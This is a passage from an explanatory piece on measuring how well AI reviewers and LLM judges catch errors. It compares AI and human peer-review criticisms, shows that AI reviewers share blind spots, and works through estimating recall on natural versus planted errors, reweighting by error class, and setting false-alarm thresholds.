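On average, one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points a human reviewer had made, about the same share as a second human did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. These figures don't measure recall, because nobody knows all the flaws in the papers, some of the human criticisms were wrong, and the AI reviewers could make at most five points each while people averaged nearly nine. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing a human had said. A study that used the human reviews as its answer key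 would have counted these as false alarms, but the scientists judged 82% of them correct.

The three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. A planted test that gives credit for pointing to the right passage, as Xi and colleagues' test does, may therefore overstate how often the reviewer understood the problem.

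AI reviewers also resembled one another more than humans did on these unaltered papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of comparisons, compared with about 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together raised about 46% of the human criticisms, but would have raised about 61% if they had covered them independently. AI reviewers therefore seem to share misses in real reviewing, as Nguyen and colleagues found they do with planted errors.

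The rankings also agree, though this is weak evidence. The scientists rated GPT's criticisms highest on average, followed by Claude's and Gemini's. Newer versions of the three finished in the same order when Zubeldia and colleagues gave them a short prompt and counted the planted errors they found in astrophysics papers. But two random orderings of three reviewers match one time in six, and the quality of a reviewer's criticisms is different from its recall.

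### How to check transfer

The most direct check is to test the same judge on natural errors in the kind of documents it will review. This requires a random sample of the documents that the judge didn't flag, as well as some that it did.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 documents and flags 500. People check 200 of the flagged documents and find errors in 120, which suggests that about 300 of the 500 are faulty. They also check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged documents and find errors in ten, which suggests another 190 faulty documents. The judge's recall is about 300/490, or 61%. Because each of those ten documents represents 19 faulty ones, the interval for recall is wide, from 46% to 77%, even if the figure of 300 is exact.

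Checkers will miss errors too. Two people labelled the sample of 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with only eight in common, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Using a different method helps more than adding a second checker, though both help. For omissions, someone can list what the source contains before looking at the document. If the checkers and the judge share a blind spot, the natural sample won't reveal it, which is one reason to keep planting errors as well.

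Once the team has a sample of natural errors, it can compare recall on planted and natural errors in each class. Suppose the judge catches 32 of 40 planted arithmetic errors and 20 of 40 natural ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, with an interval from about 10 to 50. The team can then read the 20 natural errors the judge missed and plant more like them. If that isn't possible, it can multiply future planted recall for this class by 50/80, assuming the ratio stays the same. The correction applies only to that judge and that kind of document, so the team has to estimate it again for a new model.

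Reweighting deals with a different problem, which is that the experimenter chooses the mix of planted errors. If w is a class's share of natural errors and r is the judge's recall on that class, overall recall is the sum of w × r over the classes. In three published audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The earlier judge A would catch 52% of natural errors if omissions made up 54% of them, and 30% if they made up 86%. Judge B would catch 59% and 53%. Judge B is better whenever omissions exceed 40%, so a clinic could choose it without knowing the exact mix. Reweighting can't correct for planted errors that are too easy, and it gives no weight to a class that nobody has noticed.

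Setting a threshold requires real documents that are free of errors. The team scores them, picks the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate, and tests it on a separate set of documents. If the judge flags five of 100 clean documents, its false-alarm rate could be from 2% to 11%. If it flags 50 of 1,000, the range is 4% to 7%. Someone has to confirm that the documents are clean. Otherwise, when the judge correctly flags errors that the team missed, those flags will count as false alarms, and the team will make the judge more lenient as a result.
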